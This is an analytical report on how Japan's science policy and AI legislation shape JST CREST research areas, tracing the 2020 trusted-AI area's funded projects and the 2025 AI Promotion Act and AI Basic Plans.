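# JST CREST's AI research areas and Japan's national AI policy

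## How Japanese science policy becomes a CREST research area

CREST (Core Research for Evolutional Science and Technology) is a Japanese grant programme for basic research. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public agency under the Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT), runs it and funds teams, mostly from universities, each led by one research director. Researchers compete for grants by submitting proposals under set themes, which JST calls research areas. Each area addresses a goal that MEXT has already chosen.

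CREST is a prominent source of funding in Japan for research on trustworthy AI, roughly AI whose results people have good reason to rely on. JST opened a CREST area on trusted AI in 2020 and two more AI areas in 2025. On paper, each area originates in a government decision about what the country needs. It is harder to tell whether that decision shaped the research. The answer depends first on who decides what, and on how much discretion each decision-maker leaves to the next.

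### The law and the plan

The top level of Japanese science policy is the Science and Technology Basic Act, which the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed in 1995. Under the act, the Cabinet has adopted five-year plans for science policy since 1996. An amendment that took effect in 2021 renamed it the Science, Technology and Innovation (STI) Basic Act and extended it to innovation and to the humanities and social sciences. The Cabinet adopted the current plan, the seventh STI Basic Plan, on 27 March 2026 for fiscal 2026 to 2030 (Japan's fiscal year begins in April). The full text is the Cabinet Office's *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画* (2026).

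The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, part of the Cabinet Office, coordinates the ministries. Each year the government also adopts an Integrated Innovation Strategy that sets out that year's priority measures. Both documents cover budgets, institutions and broad fields of technology, such as AI and quantum technology, but not research questions specific enough for a researcher to propose.

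### How MEXT chooses its objectives

MEXT narrows the field each year by setting strategic objectives for basic research. Its *令和8年度 戦略目標・研究開発目標について* (2026) lists six for fiscal 2026, ranging from unexplored quantum science to "digital space-time extension". Five went to JST, and the sixth, on nucleic acids, went to the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development, which runs a sister programme. MEXT does not wait for the five-year plan before setting the yearly objectives. It published the 2026 list at the end of February, a month before the Cabinet adopted the seventh plan, though officials must have known roughly what the plan would contain, since a working group had reported on its priority technologies in November 2025.

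The ministry prepared the 2026 objectives by analysing trends in research papers, interviewing experts and weighing scientific value against economic and social impact. MEXT's *戦略目標の策定について* (2019) describes the method more fully, as three steps.

Officials begin by looking at what researchers are already doing. For Japan, they search a JST-built database of publicly funded projects. According to MEXT's guideline for the process, this lets them see new concepts appear and separate lines of work join up. For the rest of the world, they use the Science Map from the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, MEXT's research institute. In the map, two papers count as related if later papers cite both, and a cluster of related papers represents a field.

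Citations, however, reflect only the recent past, and in some fields they reflect it poorly. MEXT gave this as the reason for its second step, in which it sends questionnaires to people who know the latest work and draws on the "strategic proposals" of the Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS). CRDS is a JST think tank that surveys whole fields of science and recommends themes for public investment. In the third step, the ministry holds workshops, hears from outside experts and JST's programme directors, and then decides.

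So JST helps write its own instructions. Its analysts propose themes and its directors comment on the ministry's thinking before the finished objective returns to JST as government policy. This is an official role, and JST's *令和８年度 年度計画* (2026), its work plan for the year, lists drafting and proposing research strategy first among the agency's tasks. CRDS's work also informs policy set above MEXT. The seventh plan uses CRDS figures for its target on AI-related papers as a share of all Japanese papers, which is to move Japan from tenth place among the main AI-publishing countries (7.4% in 2024) to fifth by fiscal 2030.

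MEXT set its objective on trusted AI in 2020. In November 2021, the science weekly Kagaku Shimbun (科学新聞) ran a feature on the think tank CRDS's survey of information science, *科学技術振興機構（ＪＳＴ）研究開発戦略センター（ＣＲＤＳ）が「研究開発の俯瞰報告書」発行* (2021), under a headline claiming that trusted AI was Japan's path to winning. The headline shows that CRDS and the ministry agreed, but not which persuaded the other.

The public has less say in the process. MEXT's 2019 slides show the Japanese procedure alongside the European Commission's procedure for picking research topics. The Commission's list includes a public consultation, while the Japanese list has a survey of researchers, workshops and expert opinions, but no step at which citizens comment.

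### From an objective to a running project

JST then turns the objective into one or more research areas that researchers can apply to, and appoints a research supervisor for each. The agency's council of programme directors assesses every proposed area and supervisor in advance and makes the decision. JST's *令和6年度戦略的創造研究推進事業における新規発足研究領域及び研究総括の設定について* contains the results for fiscal 2024. JST's *About our programs* lists six programme directors as of April 2025: five senior scientists, including the AI researcher Jun-ichi Tsujii, and a freelance journalist.

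The supervisor is a senior researcher and probably has more freedom than anyone else in the chain. JST thinks of an area as a temporary "virtual institute" spread over many universities and companies and headed by the supervisor. Supervisors draw up the principles of their area, define the problems it should tackle, and select projects with the help of a panel of advisors. They can also adjust the research plans of the chosen projects. An objective of a few words can therefore lead to rather different research depending on who the supervisor is.

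The objective "digital space-time extension" is a good example because the phrase means so little by itself. On 7 April 2026, JST's *戦略的創造研究推進事業における2026年度新規研究領域と研究総括の決定および研究提案の募集について* (2026) announced a CREST area on the technology for it and on "sustained value co-creation", supervised by Yoichi Motomura of the Artificial Intelligence Research Center at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. The same objective also led to an area in PRESTO, JST's programme for individual researchers. Yoshinobu Kawahara of Osaka University supervises that area, which is about combining computational science with data-driven science. However, MEXT's 2024 objective on research that runs autonomously led to a PRESTO area on AI and robots in the laboratory but no CREST area.

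JST opened the 2026 call for proposals on the day it announced the areas and closed it for CREST on 2 June. Each call covers that year's new areas and those of the previous two years, so each area recruits three times. In its advance notice, JST (2026) told applicants that the schedule depended on the Diet passing the budget.

According to JST's *What is CREST?*, the supervisor and advisors first read the proposals and then interview the best applicants. Selection depends on fit with policy as well as scientific quality. In the instructions for a 2023 joint call with France, JST asked reviewers whether a proposal would contribute to the strategic objective and fit the area's purpose, as well as whether it was original basic research of high international standing. Government policy affects individual scientists' plans most directly at this stage, after MEXT has worded it and the supervisor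 has interpreted it.

In the 2025 round, JST planned to select projects between June and August and start them on 1 October, according to JST (2025). The agency signs a research agreement with the director's university or institute. A CREST team, typically 5 to 20 people, receives a total of 150 to 500 million yen for up to five and a half years, so a project that starts in October can run to the end of a fiscal year in March. The same limits appear in JST's *戦略的創造研究推進事業（CREST・さきがけ）* (2016), so rising prices and wages have made the grants worth less. About three years in, the supervisor and advisors review each project. Further evaluations follow when the project ends and some time afterwards, and JST publishes the results.

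An area that opened in 2026 will take its last teams in the autumn of 2028, and they can work until the spring of 2034, three years after the seventh plan expires. At any given time, therefore, most CREST research serves objectives that MEXT set some years earlier, when AI may have been quite different.

### CREST, PRESTO and the AIP Project

A PRESTO researcher works alone, is usually young, and receives 30 to 40 million yen over at most three and a half years. PRESTO areas are meant to bring these researchers together across disciplines and let them try riskier ideas. CREST funds established leaders who can direct several groups, and they are expected to train the younger members of their teams. JST often opens a CREST area and a PRESTO area under the same objective.

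CREST and PRESTO belong to a larger JST programme, 戦略的創造研究推進事業 (Strategic Basic Research Programs). It also includes ACT-X, which gives small grants to early-career researchers, and ERATO, which gives a single leader about 1.2 billion yen. PRESTO's forerunner dates from 1991 and CREST's from 1995, and the government merged these forerunners into the present programme in 2002.

MEXT's *戦略的創造研究推進事業(新技術シーズ創出)* (2026) cites two 2025 Nobel laureates as evidence of the programme's success: Shimon Sakaguchi, who had grants from PRESTO and CREST, and Susumu Kitagawa, who had one from ERATO. It adds that about 15% of the programme's papers are among the most cited 10% worldwide, compared with 10% of papers from Japan as a whole. This is a good record, but it is weak evidence that the grants caused it, because supervisors pick researchers who are already strong and would presumably have beaten the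 national average with other funding.

AI research has one more layer of organisation. In 2016 MEXT began to group its research on AI, big data, the Internet of Things and cybersecurity under the AIP (Advanced Integrated Intelligence Platform) Project. One half of the project is a standing institute, the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project at RIKEN, Japan's large public research organisation. The other half is JST's AIP Network Lab, which links the CREST, PRESTO and ACT-X areas in these fields. Each area still follows from an objective, but the Network Lab connects teams who won their grants under different objectives. Some researchers work in both halves of the project. Ichiro Takeuchi, for example, supervises the PRESTO area on AI and robots and also leads a team at the RIKEN centre.

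### AI in the fifth, sixth and seventh plans

The AIP Project began in the same year as the fifth plan (fiscal 2016 to 2020), and they share much of their vocabulary. In the fifth plan, the government introduced Society 5.0, its name for a society that joins cyberspace and physical space so closely that goods and services can fit each person's needs. AI was one of the base technologies for this, along with big data analysis, the Internet of Things and cybersecurity. JST still explains the purpose of its basic research programmes with the fifth plan's definition of innovation, under which new knowledge must lead to economic, social or public value.

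The sixth plan (fiscal 2021 to 2025) kept Society 5.0 as the goal. It listed AI, biotechnology, quantum technology and materials among the fields with their own government strategies; the AI strategy dated from 2019. The plan also introduced *sōgōchi*, the idea that natural scientists should combine their knowledge with that of the humanities and social sciences. This idea was arguably more useful for research on how people and AI coexist than anything in the plan about AI itself.

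By the seventh plan Society 5.0 has moved into the background and AI has moved to the front, in two separate roles.

First, AI appears as a technology that Japan must not be without. The Cabinet chose 17 "emerging and foundational" technology areas and, from these, six "national strategic technology areas", based on their growth potential, their novelty and Japan's strength in them. AI and advanced robotics come first among the six, ahead of quantum technology, semiconductors, biotechnology, fusion energy and space. The six qualify for support ranging from training schemes to a new tax credit for company research. CREST is named as one of the programmes through which ministries should direct money to the 17 areas. The entry for AI covers machine-learning software and the core technology of AI robots, but doesn't mention safety or trust.

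Its second role is as a tool for scientists, under the English slogan "AI for Science". The Cabinet wants AI used in every stage of research, from forming hypotheses to simulation, experiment and data analysis, and laboratories that run largely by themselves. It pairs this with "Science for AI", research on AI itself. This includes work on trustworthiness, specifically the transparency and reliability of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most current AI products are built.

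MEXT spelled this out in a draft strategy of March 2026, *AI for Scienceの推進に向けた基本的な戦略方針* (2026). The ministry wants 3,000 examples of AI use in science within three years. It treats research on trustworthy AI and the ability to develop AI without depending on other countries as matters of national security, and it names JST's strategic programme among those it will work with. For fiscal 2026 it set aside 18 billion yen for AI-driven research and development, up from 17.7 billion, according to MEXT's *「AI for Science」による科学研究の革新* (2026). JST's PRESTO area on AI and robots in research had started two years earlier, before the ministry drafted its plan.

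### The money

The seventh plan is urgent in tone because Japan's research standing has declined. Japan used to rank fourth in the world by number of papers in the top 10% by citations in their field, but for 2021 to 2023 it ranked 13th. The Cabinet partly blames university research spending, which has been flat since the 2000s while other countries raised theirs. It aims for third place by 2035.

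Yet by its own account the government budgeted 43.6 trillion yen for science and technology under the sixth plan, far above its target of 30 trillion, although that sum includes money in multi-year funds that researchers will only spend under the seventh. The shortfall was in combined government and business spending, which reached 86.3 trillion yen in fiscal 2021 to 2024, against a target of about 120 trillion for the full five years. Meeting the target would have taken 33.7 trillion in the last year alone, after an average of under 22 trillion a year in the first four.

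In chapter 7 of the new plan the Cabinet nonetheless set higher targets for fiscal 2026 to 2030: 60 trillion yen from the government and 180 trillion from government and business combined. The combined target works out to 36 trillion a year, about two thirds more than the recent average. Only 45 trillion of the government's 60 trillion is science budget as earlier plans counted it, barely more than the 43.6 trillion of the previous five years. The rest is to come from sources such as tax breaks for research, public lending, the returns of a university endowment fund and a growth strategy that the government had not yet written.

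The implications for CREST depend on two passages in chapter 2, section 1. Both name the Strategic Basic Research Programs, but neither mentions AI. In one, the Cabinet promises stronger long-term support, through these programmes and two other schemes, for young researchers who take on challenging work. This would mainly benefit PRESTO. The other passage is more relevant to CREST. In it, the Cabinet classes the programme as "policy-responsive" research and calls for a nurturing approach, in which teams form in stages and support grows as the value of a new field becomes clear.

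The programme's budget for fiscal 2026 is an estimated 44.1 billion yen, which covers CREST, PRESTO, ERATO and ACT-X in every field from quantum physics to cell biology. That is about 4.5% of the ministry's science and technology budget, which MEXT's *令和8年度科学技術予算について* (2026) puts at 986.3 billion yen. In August 2026 MEXT asked for 48.4 billion yen for the following year, nearly 10% more, to pay for additional PRESTO and CREST projects. It quoted both passages from the plan at the top of the request. MEXT thus used a Cabinet decision directly to argue for funding more projects, but the subjects of those projects are left to the yearly objectives.

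## The 2019 AI principles and the CREST area on trusted AI

"Trusted AI" was one of five objectives that MEXT set for JST in fiscal 2020. The ministry based it on two 2019 government documents, the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI and AI Strategy 2019. JST created a CREST area and a PRESTO area in response. The CREST area is useful for studying whether policy affected research, because its supervisor used the Social Principles when telling applicants what to propose.

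### The Social Principles

A 25-member expert council chaired by Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo wrote the principles. Its members included AI researchers, lawyers, and managers from companies such as Toyota, Hitachi and NEC. The government's Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council adopted the principles in March 2019.

The English version, the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, starts from three values. Dignity means that people use AI as a tool and neither depend on it too much nor let others control them with it. Diversity and inclusion means that people of different backgrounds can each pursue their own well-being. Sustainability means using AI to reduce social disparities and deal with problems such as climate change. Seven principles follow:

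- **Human-centric:** AI must not infringe human rights, and people must decide for themselves how to use it.
- **Education and literacy:** everyone should be able to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science.
- **Privacy protection:** AI that uses personal data must not infringe anyone's freedom, dignity or equality.
- **Security:** society should weigh the risks of AI against its benefits, and support research on assessing and reducing them.
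- **Fair competition:** no country or company should exploit a dominant position in AI to collect data or compete unfairly.
- **Fairness, accountability and transparency:** AI should not discriminate unjustly, and people should get suitable explanations of when it is in use, where its data come from and how anyone has checked its results.
- **Innovation:** universities, companies and government should work together across borders, including on ways to confirm the quality and reliability of AI.

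The principles are not binding. The council asked society, and lawmakers and officials in particular, to pay attention to them, but set no penalties. It also wanted developers and companies to adopt their own principles and comply with them. The word "non-binding" appears only in the passage on those developer and company principles, and it describes the international framework through which the council hoped countries would share the results of their discussions. The council left room to revise the whole document later.

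The council also declined to define AI. It reasoned that engineers nearly always build AI into larger systems, so it applied the principles to "highly complex information systems in general". This decision later affected who could apply to CREST.

### AI Strategy 2019

Three months later the government adopted a more practical plan, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019). The plan set four aims for Japan. The country was to have more people with AI skills, relative to its population, than any other country, and to lead in applying AI to industries that deal with the physical world, such as manufacturing, medicine and logistics. It was also to develop technology that lets people of all kinds take part in society, and to take a leading role in international networks for AI research and education.

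In the chapter on research, the council admitted that Japan had begun to lag noticeably in fundamental AI research and that its basic and applied researchers rarely worked together. It proposed to concentrate on AI for the physical world and AI for inclusion. Both would depend on "Trusted Quality AI", by which it meant the technology and practical know-how for building AI of high and reliable quality. The council wanted this both to put the Social Principles into practice and to give Japan a competitive advantage.

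An appendix divides the research into tasks, each with a deadline and a responsible ministry. Under Trusted Quality AI, MEXT was to develop ways to protect privacy and remove bias by fiscal 2025. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry was to develop quality assurance for AI output, and the two ministries were to work together on AI that can explain its judgements. The appendix does not assign tasks to individual funding programmes, so MEXT still had to decide how to pay for its share.

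### The objective and the two research areas

MEXT's *Trusted AI* names both documents in its first paragraph and takes the phrase "Trusted Quality AI" from the strategy. It then gives technical reasons for the research. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, needs a lot of labelled data, its results are hard to explain, and it can be unfair or fail in unfamiliar situations. People can also falsify the data. MEXT set three targets: new technologies that overcome the limits of current AI, technologies that make AI systems reliable and safe, and technologies that make data trustworthy and support decisions and consensus.

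MEXT itself added part of the target on data and consensus. The strategy's tasks under Trusted Quality AI do not include detecting fakes or helping people reach agreement.

JST made the three targets the themes of a CREST area, "Core Technologies for Trusted Quality AI Systems", and appointed Akiko Aizawa of the National Institute of Informatics as supervisor. Under the theme of overcoming limits, applicants could propose, for example, combining deep learning with logical reasoning. The theme of reliability and safety covered explanation, bias removal, robustness in unforeseen cases and quality assurance for whole systems. The theme of data and decisions ranged from detecting fakes to helping groups agree.

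JST capped funding at 300 million yen per team, excluding indirect costs, in its 2021 call, *信頼される AIシステムを支える基盤技術*, and kept the same cap in 2022. Across the 2020, 2021 and 2022 calls, it received 128 applications and funded 12, or 9%, according to Aizawa's *研究領域「信頼される AI システムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価用資料* (2025), the supervisor's report for the area's interim evaluation. The 12 grants total about 3.7 billion yen.

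The calls of 2021 and 2022 were also open to joint teams from Japan and France. Each pair of leaders submitted one proposal in English to both JST and the ANR, the French national research agency. Both agencies had to approve it, and JST judged it against the ordinary Japanese proposals. Eight pairs applied and none won a grant. Aizawa later looked for partners through the US National Science Foundation, also without success.

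The PRESTO area under the same objective recruited in the same three years, and Hiroki Arimura of Hokkaido University supervised it. JST's *The Fundamental Technologies for Trustworthy AI* describes a more theoretical programme. Arimura asked for new mathematical methods and new ways to state problems such as fairness and transparency, rather than extensions of existing AI. The area also covered data privacy, new kinds of data and tasks, and methods for designing and operating AI systems. The two areas shared some seminars and people. Hisashi Kashima, for instance, leads a CREST team and advises the PRESTO area.

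### From a principle to a bank's data

The principle of fairness, accountability and transparency includes a demand for explanations that recurs at each later stage. In the strategy, it became the task of making deep learning's judgements understandable. MEXT then listed poor explainability among the weaknesses of deep learning. In its 2022 call, *Core technologies for trusted quality AI systems*, JST invited proposals for AI systems "capable of explaining the basis for their decisions/inferences".

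In that round JST funded Shohei Shimizu, then at Shiga University and now at the University of Osaka, to work on causal discovery. Most machine learning makes predictions from correlations. In his talk *因果AIへの招待*, Shimizu (2025) used chocolate to show why correlations are not always enough. Countries where people eat more chocolate tend to have more Nobel laureates, so a model can predict the number of prizes from chocolate consumption, but it does not follow that a country could win more prizes by eating more chocolate.

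Statisticians use a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to answer causal questions. Normally an expert has to draw it, but as JST's *Trusted quality AI systems* points out, people often don't know enough about the subject to do so. Causal discovery infers the graph from data and assumptions.

A method that Shimizu and colleagues published in 2006 is one example of how this can work. Suppose that x causes y, and that y is a multiple of x plus a random disturbance independent of x. Fitting a line to predict y from x leaves errors that are independent of x, but fitting one to predict x from y leaves errors that depend on y, unless x and the disturbance both follow the normal bell curve. The direction that leaves independent errors is therefore the causal one. This basic version assumes that no hidden factor influences both x and y, and that causes do not run in a circle.

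In a paper for the 2024 International Joint Conference on Neural Networks, Shimizu's team applied causal discovery to explanation by proposing a method that estimates a causal graph from data and uses it to calculate the probabilities of counterfactuals, meaning how likely it is that a result would have changed if some factor had been different. They demonstrated this on data from Shiga Bank, according to Shimizu's *信頼される AIシステムを実現するための因果探索基盤技術の確立と応用*, the project's report for fiscal 2023. A bank might use such a method to assess whether a borrower would have got a better rating with less debt. That is closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know than a list of the factors a model weighs most heavily. However, the answer depends on the accuracy of the graph, which is often hard to check without an experiment.

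The principle connects to the paper through the CREST call, but that link is rather loose. When Aizawa matched teams to the themes, she put Shimizu's under overcoming the limits of current AI, as an example of learning without large amounts of labelled data. She named six other teams under explanation, although the list was not exhaustive. Similarly, the strategy's appendix gives MEXT the task of developing methods that identify causes even when hidden factors are present, but lists it under basic theory, not Trusted Quality AI. Causal discovery would have fitted the government's plans even if the Social Principles had not mentioned explanations.

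### Consensus, crowds and surgery

Takayuki Ito of Kyoto University works on software agents that take part in online discussions and help large groups to agree. When US forces left Kabul in August 2021, the team and a partner company kept a discussion system running there, hid users' names for their safety, and passed what people wrote to UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for human settlements. The team has also run four experiments in Afghanistan and Indonesia, each with 20 to 200 people. In one case study, prejudice between ethnic groups and anxiety about the other group fell when an agent moderated the discussion and rose when none did.

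The team measured this result with questionnaires, and less prejudice is not the same as a better decision. Reviewers made a related point in October 2023 in JST's *研究領域「信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術」中間評価（課題評価）結果*. They praised the field trials but told the team to clarify how anyone could objectively evaluate "better" consensus, and what its final goal was in terms of trust in AI.

Kashima, also at Kyoto University, studies human computation, in which people do part of a computing process, for example by labelling data online. These people may be careless or biased, so whether the system can be trusted depends partly on them. Kashima's team developed an efficient way to train models on a mixture of expert annotations and weaker ones from crowds. It also published a method for combining opinions fairly when voters' attributes bias the result, and JST lists that paper among the project's main papers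 for fiscal 2023.

Kensaku Mori of Nagoya University leads a project on AI and robots for surgery. It aims to show doctors where the AI is unsure so that they can take this into account during treatment. The team has improved methods for estimating depth from flat images taken inside the abdomen. It has also built a system that guides a user's hand in delicate work and adjusts how firmly it does so according to how reliable its estimate of the best path is. The 2023 reviewers thought the academic results were excellent but wanted the team to better distinguish its work from existing image analysis and surgical robots. They also asked for measures of trust and concrete tests. Without those, it remains unclear whether doctors who see the uncertainty make better decisions.

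These reviews are useful but not fully independent, since Aizawa and the area's 12 advisors carried them out without any outside evaluators.

### What "trusted" and "safe" mean

Aizawa required applicants to state what kind of reliability they had in mind, how they would evaluate it and who would use the results, but did not impose a definition of trust. Their answers differ widely. Shinya Takamaeda of the University of Tokyo defines trust as privacy, fairness, adaptability and low energy use. Ichiro Takeuchi of Nagoya University tests whether a pattern found by AI is statistically significant or noise. Seiji Yamada of the National Institute of Informatics wants people to rely on AI exactly as much as its performance warrants, and is building a system that prompts doctors reading chest X-rays when they trust the AI too much or too little.

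By 2023 the advisors had noticed that some teams did not explain what they meant by trusted AI. Aizawa responded with group discussions and a model from JST's think tank CRDS. In this model, *trustworthiness* is a property of the AI, which researchers can support with data, while *trust* is a person's judgement and may have no good basis. Greater accuracy therefore does not guarantee that people will trust a system, and they may well trust a bad one.

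"Trusted AI" is not interchangeable with "AI safety", because "safe" has a narrower meaning here than in much current discussion of AI safety, which often includes the risk that people lose control of very capable systems. *CREST「信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術」研究総括説明* (Aizawa, 2021), a briefing for applicants, sorts the problems into deliberate harm such as attacks and fakes, accidents such as programming errors and unexpected inputs, and harm from people's unconscious biases. None of the 12 projects is about controlling highly capable AI, which is hardly surprising for an objective written in 2020.

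JST's area-wide evaluation, *CREST「信頼される AIシステムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価報告書*, rated the area excellent. It reported 530 international papers and noted that almost every team had released software, libraries or databases. Its main criticisms were that the teams cooperated too little, possibly because the area began during the pandemic, and that some researchers still assumed better AI quality would produce trust. The evaluators recommended seeking advice from sociologists, policy officials and specialists in quality assurance. They also asked researchers to tell the public under what conditions their technology works and what it can't guarantee. The paper count is impressive for 12 teams, but it is little evidence that anyone has more reason to trust AI, which was the purpose of the objective.

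### How much did the policy matter?

Aizawa describes the trusted AI area as a concrete technical path towards the Social Principles. This matches its stated purpose, but CREST was funding AI well before the principles existed. In 2016 JST opened an area on AI for innovation under Minoru Etoh and linked it to the "super-smart society" of the fifth plan. The area's targets were to analyse large and varied data, build systems that adapt to circumstances, and secure complex systems. They did not include explanation or fairness. Etoh wanted to automate and optimise work in fields from transport to farming, and the area had produced more than 500 papers by its interim evaluation. In 2017 JST added an area on interaction between people and their information environment, under Kenji Mase.

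The main change in 2020 was therefore the emphasis on trust, and even this had sources other than the Social Principles. Aizawa's 2021 briefing mentions an explainable AI programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had begun in 2017 with about 8 billion yen, more than twice what the whole CREST area would receive. It also mentions European work on trusted AI and a Japanese industrial programme on AI reliability. Since MEXT begins its search for objectives with research trends, it would probably have found this subject without the Social Principles.

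The individual projects also grew out of earlier work. Shimizu had worked on causal discovery for well over a decade. Much of the technology in Ito's system must have existed before the CREST project began, because the system was in use in Kabul less than a year later. Policy seems more likely to have helped select this research than to have created it.

The principles had a clearer effect on the area's scope. In the briefing, Aizawa took the definition of an "AI system" directly from them and concluded that many real-world information systems would qualify. She also made the person who does the trusting central to the research, and encouraged teams to include scholars of law, ethics and philosophy where useful. An area based only on the technical faults of deep learning would probably still have funded Takeuchi's statistical tests, but it seems less likely to have funded experiments on ethnic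 prejudice in Afghanistan.

### Large language models

JST chose the last three teams in 2022, and they started work that October, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. So none of the funded plans were written with ChatGPT or its successors in mind, though some teams already worked on language. Aizawa admits that nobody had foreseen the change, and asked teams to review their plans every year in light of it.

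Several teams adapted their work to language models. Ito's team used them to improve its discussion agents. Kashima's team had to rethink more, because the models could now do much of the work that human computation had relied on people to do. *人と AIの協働ヒューマンコンピュテーション基盤*, the team's report for fiscal 2024, describes redesigning its approach on the assumption that language models are available.

Kentaro Inui of Tohoku University has done the most direct work on the models themselves. His original plan was to build AI that explains its decisions in words. Language models produce such explanations easily, but an explanation can sound convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. *知識と推論に基づいて言語で説明できる AI システム* reports that models store some numerical facts about people and things in simple, low-dimensional parts of their internal representations, and that they use these parts when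 reasoning. Researchers can therefore compare some of what a model does internally with the explanation it gives. This work is still far from completing the strategy's task of making the basis of AI judgements understandable by fiscal 2025.

The area thus covers language models only through the work of individual teams, with no theme or call dedicated to them. By 2025 Aizawa thought that demand for trusted AI had far outgrown the area, while the technical foundations were still exploratory. She advised the government to coordinate research areas more closely when it set new objectives, since no single area could now cover the problems of AI. The last CREST teams on trusted AI will finish in March 2028.

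## The AI Promotion Act, the AI Basic Plans and the CREST areas of 2025

JST opened two more CREST areas on AI in 2025, five years after the trusted AI area. In between, the government revised AI Strategy 2019 twice. The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan under it that December. The new CREST areas predate the plan but address some of the same topics.

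### From AI Strategy 2019 to a law

The government first revised the strategy in June 2021, during the pandemic. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略2021の大目標と具体目標の一覧* (2022), the government kept the four aims of 2019 and added a fifth, on protecting lives and property in pandemics and large disasters.

In 2022 officials spelled out the new aim in drafts of the next AI strategy. In an early draft, the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略 2022（素案）*, they separated national emergencies from global ones and added the danger of attacks on weaknesses that rapid digitalisation creates. Although AI education had spread in schools and companies, they acknowledged that people could not yet fully feel the effects of the 2019 strategy's measures on skills, competitiveness or research. A later draft, the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略 2022（案）* (2022), has one part on imminent crises and another on putting AI into practical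 use.

ChatGPT appeared that November. In May 2023 the government formed the AI Strategy Council, a group of outside experts led by Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, to advise it on generative AI. A study group under the council later examined whether Japan needed an AI law.

### What the Act requires

The AI Promotion Act consists mainly of instructions from the Diet to the government. Its purpose is to promote AI research and use in a planned way, for the benefit of citizens and the economy. Under Article 3, Japan should keep its own ability to develop AI, partly for national security. The government must also guard against crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, for example by ensuring transparency.

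The Social Principles had deliberately left AI undefined, but the Diet defined "AI-related technology" as technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means, together with the systems that use it to turn an input into an output.

Articles 11 to 17 require the government to support research from basic science to practical use, help researchers and companies share computing facilities and datasets, and issue guidelines that follow international norms. The government must also train specialists, educate the public and cooperate with other countries. Article 16, which comes closest to regulation, requires it to follow developments in AI and analyse cases in which improper research or use has harmed people's rights. It must then give guidance, advice and information to companies, research institutes and others.

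Article 18 of the Act requires an AI Basic Plan, which the AI Strategic Headquarters drafts and the Cabinet adopts. The Prime Minister chairs the headquarters, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and all other ministers are members. The headquarters can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public agencies, including JST. On 19 December 2025 it adopted guidelines on the appropriate research, development and use of AI, as the Act calls for.

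Companies that use AI must cooperate with the government's measures, whereas universities, research institutes and citizens need only try to. The Act contains no fines for failing to comply. It protects academic freedom to some extent by requiring the government to respect researchers' independence when it makes AI policy that involves universities. The Act thus gives MEXT a reason to fund AI research but little guidance on which subjects to fund.

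### The argument over fines

The government's case for a light approach starts from the view that Japan uses too little AI. MEXT's *2030年代を見据えた情報科学技術の推進について* (2025) explains the Act as a response to slow development and use of AI in Japan, and repeats the government's aim of making Japan the easiest place in the world to develop and apply AI. In his slides *日本の最新の科学技術政策* (2025), Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, listed benefits such as relief for labour shortages, new drugs and better disaster forecasts, and risks including cyberattacks, disinformation and effects on jobs. He argued that Japan had to deal with both to make its AI industry more competitive.

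Strict rules could put off companies that already hesitate to use AI, and might soon be out of date, while officials can revise guidelines quickly. Other laws still apply, and the Diet can amend them with AI in mind. The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) describes one example, a 2026 amendment to the law on personal information. Once in force, it will let organisations pass on personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development and similar statistical work, with penalties for breaking the conditions. The government was still preparing the detailed rules in July 2026.

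The main criticism is that guidance works only on companies that are willing to follow it. If a developer ignores the guidelines or refuses to explain an incident, the headquarters can ask for cooperation but cannot compel it. Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, the most serious breaches can bring a fine of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Japanese government could presumably embarrass a company by publishing its findings, but this may worry a domestic firm more than a foreign one.

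The criticism seems weakest for everyday business uses, where data protection, copyright and liability law already give companies reasons to be careful. It is stronger for very capable models, which could do severe damage before anyone could bring a case under other laws.

### The first and second AI Basic Plans

The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) presents AI as a way to tackle a shrinking population, weak investment and stagnant wages. Because Japan had fallen behind in investment, the Cabinet planned to compete through "Trustworthy AI". The council behind AI Strategy 2019 had similarly chosen to compete on quality. The 2025 plan has four pillars: using AI throughout society, developing it in Japan, governing it, and adapting work, education and institutions to it.

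The Cabinet meant to revise the plan about once a year, but the second plan is dated 14 July 2026, less than seven months after the first. It keeps the four pillars, and the main change is its attention to agentic AI, meaning AI that repeatedly plans, acts, checks the results and corrects itself to reach a goal. The first plan mentioned AI agents as one new technology among several. By July the Cabinet Office was describing them as a foundation for running entire operations in industry, government, research and national security.

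This affected what the government thought Japan lacked. It now puts less weight on building models than on "AI implementation capabilities", which include computing power, electricity, skilled people, data and suitable rules. It also admits that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment.

The risks also look different, since one malfunction could set off others and cause a large failure, and attackers could use agents that find and exploit software vulnerabilities by themselves. It may also be unclear who is responsible when an agent does harm. A footnote describes three arrangements under discussion, in which people take part in each task, design and monitor a process that AI carries out, or use AI as a tool and keep the initiative themselves. The Cabinet does not choose among them, although the choice would matter a good deal for liability.

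For research and industry, the Cabinet gives priority to vertical AI, physical AI and AI for Science. Vertical AI systems serve a single field, such as shipbuilding or materials, and draw on that field's data and the tacit knowledge of its experienced workers. Physical AI uses such data to operate robots, vehicles and other machines. The Cabinet expects companies to adopt vertical AI first and collect data that can help develop physical AI. This is a reasonable plan for a country with a lot of industry, but it depends on companies sharing data they may regard as trade secrets. The government acknowledges that risk and promises to address it.

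AI for Science was in the first plan as well. The second adds agents that carry out parts of the research process.

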